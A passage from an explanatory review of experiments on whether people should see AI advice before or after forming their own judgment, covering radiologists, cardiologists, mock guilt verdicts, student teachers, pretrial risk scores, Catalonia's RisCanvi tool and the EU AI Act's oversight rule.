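The objection applies most directly to absolute rates. Figures such as the 64% of wrong ingredients accepted in the meal experiment, or the 59% overreliance under time pressure in the puzzles, should not be applied to a doctor who asks an AI about one patient in a morning. The objection is weaker for work that consists of a long series of similar cases, such as reading a day's scans.

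Comparisons between designs are safer because people in each condition answered equally long series or worked equally long shifts. Boredom would distort these comparisons only if it weakened checking more under one order than the other. That could happen, since a bored person can accept AI-first advice without thinking, whereas AI-follow requires an answer first, even a careless one. Recording overreliance block by block, as in Munich, but separately for AI-first and AI-follow, would show whether the gap between them widens as people tire.

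## Veterinary radiologists: AI findings shown with the X-ray or after a first reading

The people who swapped ingredients in meals or treated aliens were new to those tasks. Radiologists have read thousands of images and have settled routines, so the order of advice may affect them differently. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing AI findings with the X-ray to showing them after a first reading. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering the AI system for its clinics.

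Each radiologist read 40 X-rays, one per dog, and checked each for the same 33 possible findings. They estimated how likely each finding was, marked it present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI, an average of eight neural networks, gave a confidence for each finding, and a red triangle appeared next to the finding's name when that confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray (AI-first). The other eight filled in the whole form, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then change their answers (AI-follow). Median experience was nine years in both groups.

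Between 10 and 13 expert radiologists had already read each image independently, and the researchers favoured images on which these experts disagreed, to give the advice more chance to affect decisions. A finding counted as present if at least half of the experts had marked it. By this standard, 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (7%) were present. The AI flagged 11%, and about half of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was still 94%, because most findings on the list were absent from most dogs.

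### The pull of the flag

The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings with AI-first and 89% with AI-follow. This measure is insensitive to differences between the groups, since a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched the AI on 89%. The flagged findings are more informative. AI-first radiologists marked 71% of them as present and AI-follow radiologists 65%, a difference of about nine findings per person over the 40 images. For both comparisons, the researchers used one-sided tests and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. The difference on flagged findings (p = 0.07) would not be significant under the stricter tests that most journals expect.

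Agreement with an AI also doesn't prove that the AI influenced the radiologist, because a good radiologist and a good AI will often see the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers used regression discontinuity, a method borrowed from economics. The evidence for a finding the AI rates at 59% should be almost as strong as for one it rates at 61%, and the radiologist sees almost the same confidence figure, but only the second has a red triangle. The researchers plotted how often radiologists marked a finding as present against the AI's confidence, fitted a line on each side of 60%, and measured the gap between the lines at that threshold. Any jump there should come from the triangle, since nothing else changes abruptly at that point.

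The chance of marking a finding as present jumped by 0.24 at the threshold with AI-first and by 0.11 with AI-follow, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). In a simpler count, AI-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while AI-follow radiologists marked 25% and 40%.

The flags can explain little of the 0.11 jump among the AI-follow radiologists, who filled in the form before they saw any flags and then changed almost nothing. Perhaps the few findings just above 60% happened to be easier to see than those just below. Both groups read the same images, so any such difference would have affected both. Subtracting one group's jump from the other's therefore gives a fairer estimate of how much more the flag influenced radiologists when it appeared first, about 0.13.

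Seeing the AI's findings first influenced radiologists less when a finding was critical, meaning that the lead radiologist had classified it as needing immediate care. AI-first radiologists marked 76% of the flagged findings that were not critical, against 65% with AI-follow. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical findings and gave less thought to the flags. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, but it is consistent with the comments of the radiologists, most of whom, among those who answered, said that the AI had helped with minor or incidental findings.

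The AI-follow radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not. They revised about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were therefore nearly the same as unaided readings. The experiment had no group without AI, but this group came close to being one, so comparing the two orders was close to comparing radiologists who used the AI with radiologists who ignored it.

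### More right answers accepted, and more wrong ones

Some of the 33 findings are vague or often disputed, so the experts' majority vote is a weak standard for them. Fogliato and colleagues took the findings on which they expected little disagreement and split the results by whether the AI was right. When the AI was right, AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time and AI-follow radiologists 94%. When the AI was wrong, AI-first radiologists were right 62% of the time and AI-follow radiologists 66%.

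Each finding has only two possible answers, so these percentages are the *r* and *w* in the formula for the pair's accuracy. AI-first is two points higher on *r* and AI-follow is four points higher on *w*, so the two would be equally accurate if the AI were right about two thirds of the time (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02)). The AI's overall accuracy was 94%, and at that level the formula puts AI-first about 1.6 points ahead. Over all 33 findings, the AI-first group scored 91% and the AI-follow group 90%, both below the AI alone.

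Neither of these gaps is clearly different from zero, given their standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The standard errors were one point for each *r*, two points for the AI-first *w* and four for the AI-follow *w*, which combine to about 1.4 points for the gap in *r* and 4.5 for the gap in *w*. The break-even would be about 54% if the gap in *r* were one standard error larger, and about 87% if it were one standard error smaller. If the true gap in *w* were zero, AI-first would do better with any AI. The experiment is good evidence that the flag influenced people more when it came first, but weak evidence about which order made them more accurate.

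The published error rates also allow a finer breakdown of the same findings by whether each was really present and whether the AI flagged it.

| Finding | AI's output | Radiologist right, AI-first | Radiologist right, AI-follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Flag (right) | 89% | 92% |
| Absent | No flag (right) | 96% | 94% |
| Absent | Flag (wrong) | 59% | 64% |
| Present | No flag (wrong) | 73% | 75% |

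The AI-first group did better only when a finding was absent and the AI had not flagged it. These cases are by far the most common, so they largely determine the overall result. When a finding was present and the AI had correctly flagged it, the AI-first group did slightly worse. If these differences are real, the early advice helped by reassuring radiologists that nothing was there, and did not help them notice more disease.

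Radiologists can miss more cancers when the AI has missed them too. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, in which the AI gave 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The study compared reading with and without AI, so it does not show whether a first reading without AI would have prevented the loss. It also included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

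### Time, second opinions and what the radiologists thought of the AI

The researchers expected the extra step to slow people down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The AI-follow group often spent little time on the AI's output. Individual radiologists ranged from about one minute per image to more than six, so an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

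Early advice can also slow readers down. In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), radiologists spent longer on chest X-rays when the software's boxes were on the image from the start. In the mammography study, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none, although images with many prompts may be harder to read anyway.

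Both of Fogliato's groups asked for second opinions on about 1% of findings, but in different circumstances. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's view 11% of the time with AI-first and 6% with AI-follow. For critical findings the figures were 22% and 9%. When they and the AI agreed that a finding was present, the AI-first group asked less often (1% against 3%). Radiologists who saw the AI's answer while still deciding seem to have been more likely to treat a disagreement as a reason to check than those who had already filled in the form. In a clinic, those extra consultations might catch errors that the experiment counted against AI-first, since no colleague answered the requests. The margins of error are wide, however, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

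AI-first radiologists said the AI had been useful on 36% of images, and AI-follow radiologists on 17%. The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and reached 30 for the last five. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI made them faster, the AI-first group gave 4.2 and the AI-follow group 2.5, even though the two groups took about the same time. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the AI-follow group's low ratings to having to go back over a completed 33-entry form to look for differences. Some radiologists also complained that the tool pushed them to spend more time on findings it had got wrong.

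The researchers do not conclude that AI-first is simply the better design, and they suggest modifying it, for example by asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they reject a confident AI on a critical finding, or by calling in another radiologist. The study also differed from normal work because participants saw only one view of each animal, had no clinical history, and gave answers that affected no real patient.

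### Knee scans and heart tracings

A year later, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger advantage for AI-first in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. They ran two experiments with doctors and simulated AI systems. In the first, 12 Italian radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist saw the advice first on half of the scans and gave a diagnosis first on the other half. For half of the scans in each group, the advice came with a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

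In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 heart tracings (ECGs) with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI-first group had 23 people and the AI-follow group had 21. Everyone later saw a written explanation and could revise their diagnosis again. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant.

| | Alone | AI-follow | AI-first |
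|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, advice only: less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, advice only: more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee MRI, with heat map: less specialised | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, with heat map: more specialised | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, advice only: novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, advice only: experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |
| ECG, with explanation: novices | 45% | 67% | 82% |
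| ECG, with explanation: experts | 66% | 69% | 82% |

Radiologists were significantly more accurate with AI-first than with AI-follow in both experiments, but the knee result depends on the heat maps. With plain advice, the two orders were equally accurate or AI-follow was slightly ahead. With heat maps, the AI-follow radiologists scored no better than they had unaided, and they accepted wrong advice more often than when they saw no map. Cabitza and colleagues call this harm from explanations the "white-box paradox". None of the differences between pairs of knee conditions was significant, so the knee experiment supports only the narrower claim that AI-follow went badly when the advice came with persuasive heat maps.

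The ECG result doesn't depend on explanations, and it is large enough to be puzzling. The AI was wrong on 30% of the tracings. Even if the AI-first readers had accepted every correct AI diagnosis, they would have needed to get 40% of the tracings the AI got wrong right to reach 82%. In the counts that Campagner and colleagues later published, the AI-follow readers got only 29% of those right. So readers who saw the wrong diagnosis first resisted it better than readers who first made their own, the opposite of what anchoring predicts.

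Chance differences between two groups of about 20 may explain part of this. The format may explain more, because the readers typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. When readers struggle to think of a diagnosis, even a wrong suggestion gives them something specific to check against the tracing. Cabitza and colleagues had not expected the result either. They suggest that people who commit to a first diagnosis become reluctant to abandon it, while AI advice replaces a doctor's first hunch and the careful reasoning comes afterward.

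In November 2025, *Five Degrees of Separation*, by the same team (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues), reported both experiments again. It gives accuracies of 84% for AI-first and 77% for AI-follow on the knee scans, and 82% and 66% on the heart tracings. This is the same evidence with two more radiologists, so it should not count twice. The knee figures also fit poorly with the earlier table, in which AI-first leads by an average of about three points instead of seven. The paper added studies of spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos, but these tested only AI-follow.

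Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommended in 2023 that hospitals use AI-follow when they introduce a system, and again at regular intervals. Recording doctors' unaided judgments lets a hospital see whether their skills are declining and whether the AI improves their decisions.

### Later studies with doctors

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that the opposite order worked better. Physicians reasoned aloud while diagnosing without AI, with AI advice shown first (AI-first), or with AI advice shown after their own diagnosis (AI-follow). AI-follow gave the best accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and correctness), and working without AI gave the worst. The recordings suggest that AI-follow did best because physicians who diagnosed first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the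 AI's stated reasons. According to *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, this extra work improved their discrimination, and they also gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Talking aloud may have strengthened the effect, since explaining a diagnosis requires thinking about it.

The best order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* reports a randomised crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. They saw the AI's advice either before making their own diagnosis (AI-first) or after it (AI-follow). On cases of medium difficulty, AI-follow made them reflect and improved their decisions. On difficult cases it could make their decisions worse, because they resisted advice that contradicted the diagnosis they had already given. AI-first reduced this resistance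 but risked automation bias on simpler cases. The paper's explanation for the resistance is that contradiction threatens the professional identity of senior experts, whose standing depends on their own judgment.

Resistance of that kind would also explain the veterinary radiologists' 5% revision rate, but so would unwillingness to go back over 33 entries. Under AI-follow, good advice only helps if people revise their first answers. The ECG readers and the knee radiologists mostly kept their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and both groups performed worse overall with AI-follow than with AI-first. Yin's physicians had one diagnosis to reconsider at a time and reasons they could check, and they made good use of advice that contradicted them. A heat map shows which parts of an image the AI relied on but gives no reason that a doctor can dispute, which may be why it led the knee radiologists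 to accept errors.

The AI's accuracy also matters, but it can't explain the pattern alone. The break-even formula predicts that AI-follow will do relatively better with a weak AI, yet AI-first had its largest lead with the weakest AI, which was 70% accurate. The ECG readers must therefore have used the advice differently from the veterinary radiologists.

The figures for *r* and *w* describe how doctors responded to the AI tools in these studies and should not be applied to current systems. Fogliato's flags came from image classifiers built by 2021, and the researchers in the Italian experiments set the AI's accuracy themselves. Newer comparisons are scarce because, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), most studies still evaluate algorithms without the radiologists who will use them.

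Many breast screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a person read each mammogram first, and a human reader followed. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. This is evidence against the idea that doctors defer to a first opinion because a machine produced it, although the AI's errors may simply have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

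## Guilt verdicts and classroom decisions: wrong advice before or after a first judgment

Officials who take advice from software often can't check it as directly as a radiologist can by looking at an image again, because the advice concerns disputed evidence or what a person will do in the future. Prisons in Catalonia, for example, use the RisCanvi tool to rate each inmate's risk of reoffending. Staff see the rating first and then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) simulated this procedure in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* to test what happens when the rating is wrong, and whether it helps to ask people for their own judgment first.

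### Three defendants and an invented AI

The 150 participants, Spaniards recruited online, each judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The AI was therefore right two thirds of the time, close to the accuracy of real risk tools, but the participants did not know how accurate it was.

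Everyone read the witness statements before seeing any rating. The AI-first group (76 people) then saw the AI's rating and confirmed it or replaced it with high, medium or low. On the next screen, where the rating no longer appeared, they gave a final judgment. The AI-follow group (74 people) recorded their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or replaced it.

The paper's main result is that, in the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the AI-follow group judged correctly, against 36.8% of the AI-first group. Both figures come from the screen without the rating, which the AI-follow group reached before seeing any advice on the case and the AI-first group reached after seeing the wrong rating. The comparison therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that judging first protects people from it, because the AI-follow group had not yet seen the advice.

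The answers that people gave with the rating on screen are a better test of protection.

| Case where the AI was wrong | AI-first | AI-follow |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without the rating on screen | 36.8% (after the advice) | 66.2% (before the advice) |
| Right, with the rating on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Copied the AI's rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Chose "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |

Once both groups had seen the wrong rating, the gap between them shrank from 29 points to nine, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.256). The AI-follow group had lost 23 points between its first and last answers. The AI-first group barely improved when it looked again without the rating, going from 26 right answers to 28.

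The experiment had about 75 people in each group, too few to measure a gap of nine points precisely. The 95% interval runs from about seven points in favour of AI-first to about 25 points in favour of AI-follow. Judging first may therefore have given some protection that the experiment was too small to detect.

Few people in either group copied the AI. Most of those who got the case wrong with the AI's rating on screen chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the one the witnesses supported. The researchers had included that option to distinguish people who followthe AI from people who had become unsure. In a real prison, a rating of medium instead of low could still matter to the inmate.

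Correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of the AI-follow group. This comparison has the same limitation, since the AI-follow group again answered before seeing the rating. Agudo and colleagues do not report that group's answers to these two cases after the advice, so *r* for AI-follow is missing and a break-even accuracy cannot be calculated.

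### Nine defendants and a finer scale

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico, Spain and Chile. Each person judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. To make the right verdict obvious, the researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and kept five clear ones per case. People now gave their own judgment of the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high), but they still used the three categories to confirm or replace the AI's rating.

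When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the AI-first group put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, while the AI-follow group, who had not yet seen the rating, put it at 18.1. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 70.8 for the AI-first group and 79.8 for the AI-follow group. Seeing the wrong rating first moved the average judgment nine or ten points towards the AI's suggestion, but it still favoured the verdict the statements pointed to.

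With the rating on screen, the groups were again alike. In the AI-first group, 29.5% judged all three misleading cases correctly and 24.2% copied at least one wrong rating. In the AI-follow group, the figures were 31.3% and 21.1%. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong advice brought the AI-follow group down to the level of the AI-first group, as it had before. Their evidence for a fall is weaker this time, because the AI-follow group gave its first answers on the 100-point scale and its last ones in three categories, which are not comparable. The similarity between the two groups' final answers does not depend on that comparison.

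Correct advice probably helped a little in this experiment, although the researchers report that it made no difference. Their overall test found a reliable effect (p = 0.022), with the AI-first group slightly closer to the evidence in both kinds of case. The differences were small and not significant when they tested the cases of guilt and innocence separately. The cases were easy by design, which left little room for advice to help.

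### Student teachers and misleading recommendations

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found protection against misleading advice that lasted after people had seen it. The participants were 240 student teachers at one Chinese university. Yan analysed 218, excluding 12 who failed an attention check and 10 who finished the main task in under eight minutes.

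For each of 12 classroom scenarios, students chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of a panel of seven experts, so a random guess would succeed one time in 16. One scenario described a pupil who rarely volunteered in class discussion but took notes and finished the work. The experts judged that silence alone was too little evidence of low engagement. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the pupil's silence showed low engagement.

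Yan drafted the recommendations with GPT-4 and edited them. Every scenario had a sound recommendation and a misleading one. The misleading one contained a single teaching error but kept the same professional tone. Each student with AI help received six of each, without knowing which was which. The test had two versions, and scenarios with sound advice in one had misleading advice in the other.

The AI-follow group chose a plan and a rationale, saw the recommendation and then answered again. The AI-first group saw the recommendation together with the scenario, answered, and gave a final answer after a neutral prompt invited them to reread the scenario. A third group worked without AI and received the same prompt. The table shows the final answers of the two groups with AI.

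| Final answers | AI-first | AI-follow |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Misleading advice: copied both the plan and the rationale | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Misleading advice: some other wrong answer | 16.0% | 20.7% |
| Sound advice: right | 66.2% | 65.2% |

Both groups had seen the recommendations by the time they gave these answers, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the 66.2% and 36.8% figures from the first guilt experiment. Yan reports the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Under misleading advice, the ratio was 1.91 in favour of the AI-follow group (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). That group was right about 1.4 times as often as the AI-first group (53.5% against 37.3%), which is less than the odds ratio might suggest. The odds ratio for copying the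 misleading recommendation in full was 0.40, so the AI-follow group's odds of doing so were less than half the AI-first group's.

The result held up in several checks. The ratio was 1.81 when Yan put the excluded students back in, and it stayed between 1.86 and 1.98 when Yan removed each scenario in turn. The AI-follow group did better on the plans (60.8% versus 43.9%) and on the rationales (58.5% versus 40.6%), so the advantage did not come only from the strict scoring.

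Students who judged first were still sometimes misled, changing a right answer to a wrong one on 10.3% of the scenarios with misleading advice. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on 19.5% of the scenarios with sound advice.

When the advice was sound, Yan found no significant difference between the orders. The raw scores were one point apart. After adjustment for each student's performance on six practice scenarios without AI, the odds ratio was 0.82, which corresponds to a loss of four or five points from judging first. Its 95% interval (0.60 to 1.13) runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about three. For the rationales alone, the ratio was 0.73 and close to significance (p = 0.062). Yan did not design the experiment to establish equivalence, and the results are consistent with a meaningful loss from judging first when the advice is good.

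The experiment has other weaknesses. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order. Answers counted as right if they matched those approved by a panel whose members did not always agree, and the same panel judged the quality of the recommendations. About two weeks later, most of the students took a short test without AI. The groups' scores did not differ reliably (47.2% for AI-follow, 40.8% for AI-first and 45.2% for the group that never had AI), so the experiment gives no firm evidence that judging first improves later unaided work.

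### Advice that is wrong half the time

An experiment in which half the advice is wrong favours judging before seeing the advice, because a point gained when the advice is wrong counts as much as a point lost when it is right. With a more accurate AI, the gain counts for less.

In Yan's experiment, AI-follow gained 16.2 points when the advice was misleading. How accurate the AI must be for AI-first to do as well overall depends on how much AI-follow lost when the advice was sound, and the experiment measured that loss poorly.

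| Assumed loss from judging first when advice is sound | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 point (raw scores) | 94% |
| 4.5 points (adjusted estimate) | 78% |
| 12 points (lower end of the interval) | 57% |

Judging first therefore works better than AI-first when the AI is right half the time, even on the least favourable of these assumptions. If the adjusted estimate is right, AI-first would work better with any AI that is right more than about 78% of the time, and most tools a school would consider buying should be that accurate.

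Yan's odds ratios imply that students without AI were right on about half of the scenarios. Averaged over sound and misleading advice, the AI-first group was right on 52% and the AI-follow group on 59%. Students who saw the advice first thus gained almost nothing overall, because the harm from bad recommendations cancelled the benefit of good ones. Students who judged first did better than both the unaided group and the AI, which meets the definition of complementarity, but the AI was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. The comparison with unaided students is also rough, because the AI-follow group did not receive the prompt to reread the scenario.

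### Why the protection lasted in one study and not the other

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The first guilt experiment was too imprecise to rule out the lasting 16-point advantage that Yan found. The second was larger and found a gap of less than two points, although its strict measure required all three answers to be right.

The studies differ in how much accuracy people lost after seeing wrong advice. In the first guilt experiment, the AI-follow group's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. Yan's AI-follow students abandoned a correct answer in 10.3% of the misleading scenarios, so their accuracy cannot have fallen by more than that. No explanation for this difference has been directly tested, because the two studies differed in many ways at once.

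The last screen is one possible explanation for the studies' different results. Agudo and colleagues asked the AI-follow group to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so people who wanted to keep their first answer had to reject the rating and choose their answer again. Yan's students filled in their own plan and rationale a second time, and the AI's answer was never the default. The guilt experiment also offered "medium" as a compromise, which 43% of the AI-follow group chose. Yan's students had no middle option, but they could keep their answer, take the AI's or choose something else.

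The experiments also differed in what the AI-first groups had read before they saw the advice. Yan's group saw the recommendation along with the scenario, so the advice could shape how they read it. In the guilt experiments, even the AI-first group had read all the witness statements before the rating appeared. Many of them may already have reached a verdict, which would make the two orders more alike than they seem. This would explain why the AI-first group did not end up further behind, but not why the AI-follow group's performance fell so much.

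The task may also matter. Yan's students had to choose a reason for their plan before seeing the AI's recommendation, which gave them something specific to compare it with. Yan suggests this explanation but did not measure how the students made the comparison. Participants judging guilt received a rating without a reason, so those who disagreed had no argument to check for flaws.

The AI's error rate could have raised or lowered trust in its advice. In the first guilt experiment, the AI was right twice before it was wrong, which may have built trust. Yan's students received as many bad recommendations as good ones. Those who judged first had a better chance of noticing this because they could see how often the AI disagreed with them, but nobody told them which recommendations were wrong.

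The extra review step in Yan's study probably does not explain the AI-first group's poor results. It prompted students to reread the scenario without showing them the recommendation again. If this had any effect, it should have helped them catch errors, but they still copied almost half of the misleading recommendations. Participants in the guilt-verdict study also gained little from a second look without the advice. Prompting people to reconsider seems to help much less than having them record a judgment before they see the advice, although neither study varied the prompt by itself.

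### Predicting who will fail to appear in court

Agudo and colleagues and Yan decided in advance which advice would be wrong. With a real risk score, nobody can see the errors at the time. Green and Chen tested the two orders with such a score in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. To predict whether a defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court, they trained a model on the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial. They built a second model to predict whether borrowers would default on loans.

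The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,156 for the court task and 732 for the loan task. Each worker read 40 short profiles and estimated each person's risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Some worked without the model, some saw the model's estimate with the profile (AI-first), and some made their own estimate, then saw the model's and could revise theirs (AI-follow). Other groups saw an explanation of the model's estimate, learned the true outcome after each case, or had the model's estimate already filled in on the form.

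Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A confident correct prediction scores close to 1, a confident wrong one scores close to 0, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Average score | Court | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| AI-follow, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
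| AI-follow, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

AI-follow was significantly better than AI-first in both tasks (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019) and was the best of all the ways of showing the estimate. The model alone still outperformed every group, so no group achieved complementarity.

However, the differences are very small. In the court task, people working alone scored the same as someone who would answer 50% every time. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so a person who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, the same as the AI-follow group.

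The AI-follow group's first estimates explain much of its advantage. Although people made these estimates before seeing the model's estimate for that case, they scored well above those of people who worked alone and almost level with the AI-first group's. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since after every case people could compare their own estimate with the model's and correct their sense of how high the risks usually are. AI-follow helped by teaching people to predict more like the model, whereas in Yan's experiment it helped them resist bad advice. An experiment with only one case per person would show the resistance to bad advice but not the learning.

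People could not accurately judge their own accuracy or the model's in either task. They did not reliably follow the model more closely when its predictions were better, and in the AI-follow groups, those who rated the model as more accurate had tended to see it perform worse. The researchers count this as a failure of reliability. It limits the benefit of judging first, because people who have made their own estimate have a reason to question the advice but still cannot tell which of the two is wrong.

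### Whether the order changes racial bias

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), showed or withheld a risk score for American defendants but did not vary the order of advice and first judgment. Among its 554 participants, a score higher than people's usual estimate raised their predictions 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

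In the later experiment, the AI-follow group showed the smallest racial differences in the model's influence, which Green and Chen measured in much the same way as the weight of advice. When the model's estimate was above the human one, its influence in the AI-first group was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap in the AI-follow group was 0.07.

This comparison is uncertain because the researchers measured influence from a different baseline in each group. For AI-follow, they used each person's own first estimate. AI-first participants gave no first estimate, so the researchers used the average of the people who worked alone. The AI-follow figure would therefore leave out any racial bias in a person's first estimate.

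A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions with the model's. AI-first participants' predictions were higher than the model's for Black defendants and lower for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. In the AI-follow group, the gap was 0.6 points and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Predicting first thus seems to have reduced the bias, but the participants were members of the public, and judges might respond differently.

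### RisCanvi outside the laboratory

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi, a tool for assessing prison inmates, in 2009. Staff answer ten questions about each inmate in the short version or 43 in the full one, and the tool rates the risk of five events, including violence in prison and reoffending after release. Officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, according to Saura and Aragó, whom Agudo and colleagues cite. Jordi Camps, a manager in the Catalan prison service, put the figure at 1% in *RisCanvi*, an El País article by Pascual (2021).

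Agudo and colleagues contrast this near-total agreement with the 16.7% of their participants who accepted the wrong rating in the first experiment. But the prison figure measures agreement with all ratings, right and wrong, while the laboratory figure measures agreement only with a wrong one. An official who rejected every wrong rating would still agree with most ratings if most were right.

The researchers add that only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi rated as high risk went on to reoffend. That figure covers only the high ratings. In Dribia Data Research's audit of the tool, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), most ratings were low, and most inmates did not commit the offence being rated. About 7% of the inmates in the data reoffended violently. The full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of them and gave a high rating for violent reoffending to 10% of the other inmates. These numbers mean that about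 17% of the high ratings were correct, close to the 18% that Agudo and colleagues cite, but that only about 14% of all ratings were wrong. Even an official who knew which inmates would reoffend would have had reason to change only that 14%.

A departure rate of 3.2% is well below that, so officials are probably letting some errors through. But they cannot know outcomes in advance, and a low rate does not prove that they are deferring to the tool. Staff judgment also affects the rating itself, because the tool calculates it from answers that staff supply. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who receive the same 43 answers predict about as well as the tool does. Officials and the tool may often agree simply because they use the same information.

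The organisation gives officials another reason to agree. Anyone who wants to change a RisCanvi rating needs a second person's approval. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that an official who overrides a rating carries the blame alone if the inmate then offends, while an official who accepts a wrong rating can blame the system. Police who use VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the danger to victims of gender violence, changed about 5% of its ratings, according to an audit he cites. They could only raise a rating, and had to justify doing so in writing. If he is right, asking officials to judge first would not remove their main reason for agreeing.

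The existing records contain no unaided judgments, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart. A prison service could collect some by asking staff to rate a sample of inmates before RisCanvi does. The Catalan government said it would update the algorithm in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), so the older figures may not apply to the tool staff use now.

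### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its 2021 draft classed tools like RisCanvi as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Martínez Cristóbal explains that, under paragraph 4(b), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and depart from the system's output.

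These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The rule requires awareness but does not specify whether officials should judge before or after they see the advice. None of the experiments here tested awareness alone. Green and Chen's results give some reason to doubt that awareness would be enough, since their participants could not tell how accurate the model was under any of the designs.

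Martínez Cristóbal concludes that human oversight under the Act does not work in practice, because officials lack the time, training and institutional support to disagree. He draws on audits, legal sources and organisational theory. His case about Spanish offices is plausible, but he does not measure how officials would decide under different procedures.

Agudo and colleagues propose instead that the official decide first, the AI then check the decision for possible errors, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. The first judgment would stay on record, and the official would not have to revise it in response to the AI. They base this proposal on their finding that people who had judged correctly often moved away from the right answer after seeing a wrong rating. They did not test the arrangement, and the short-handed offices that Martínez Cristóbal describes may not have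 staff for the third role.

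## Doctors with a GPT-4 assistant: AI opinion first or second

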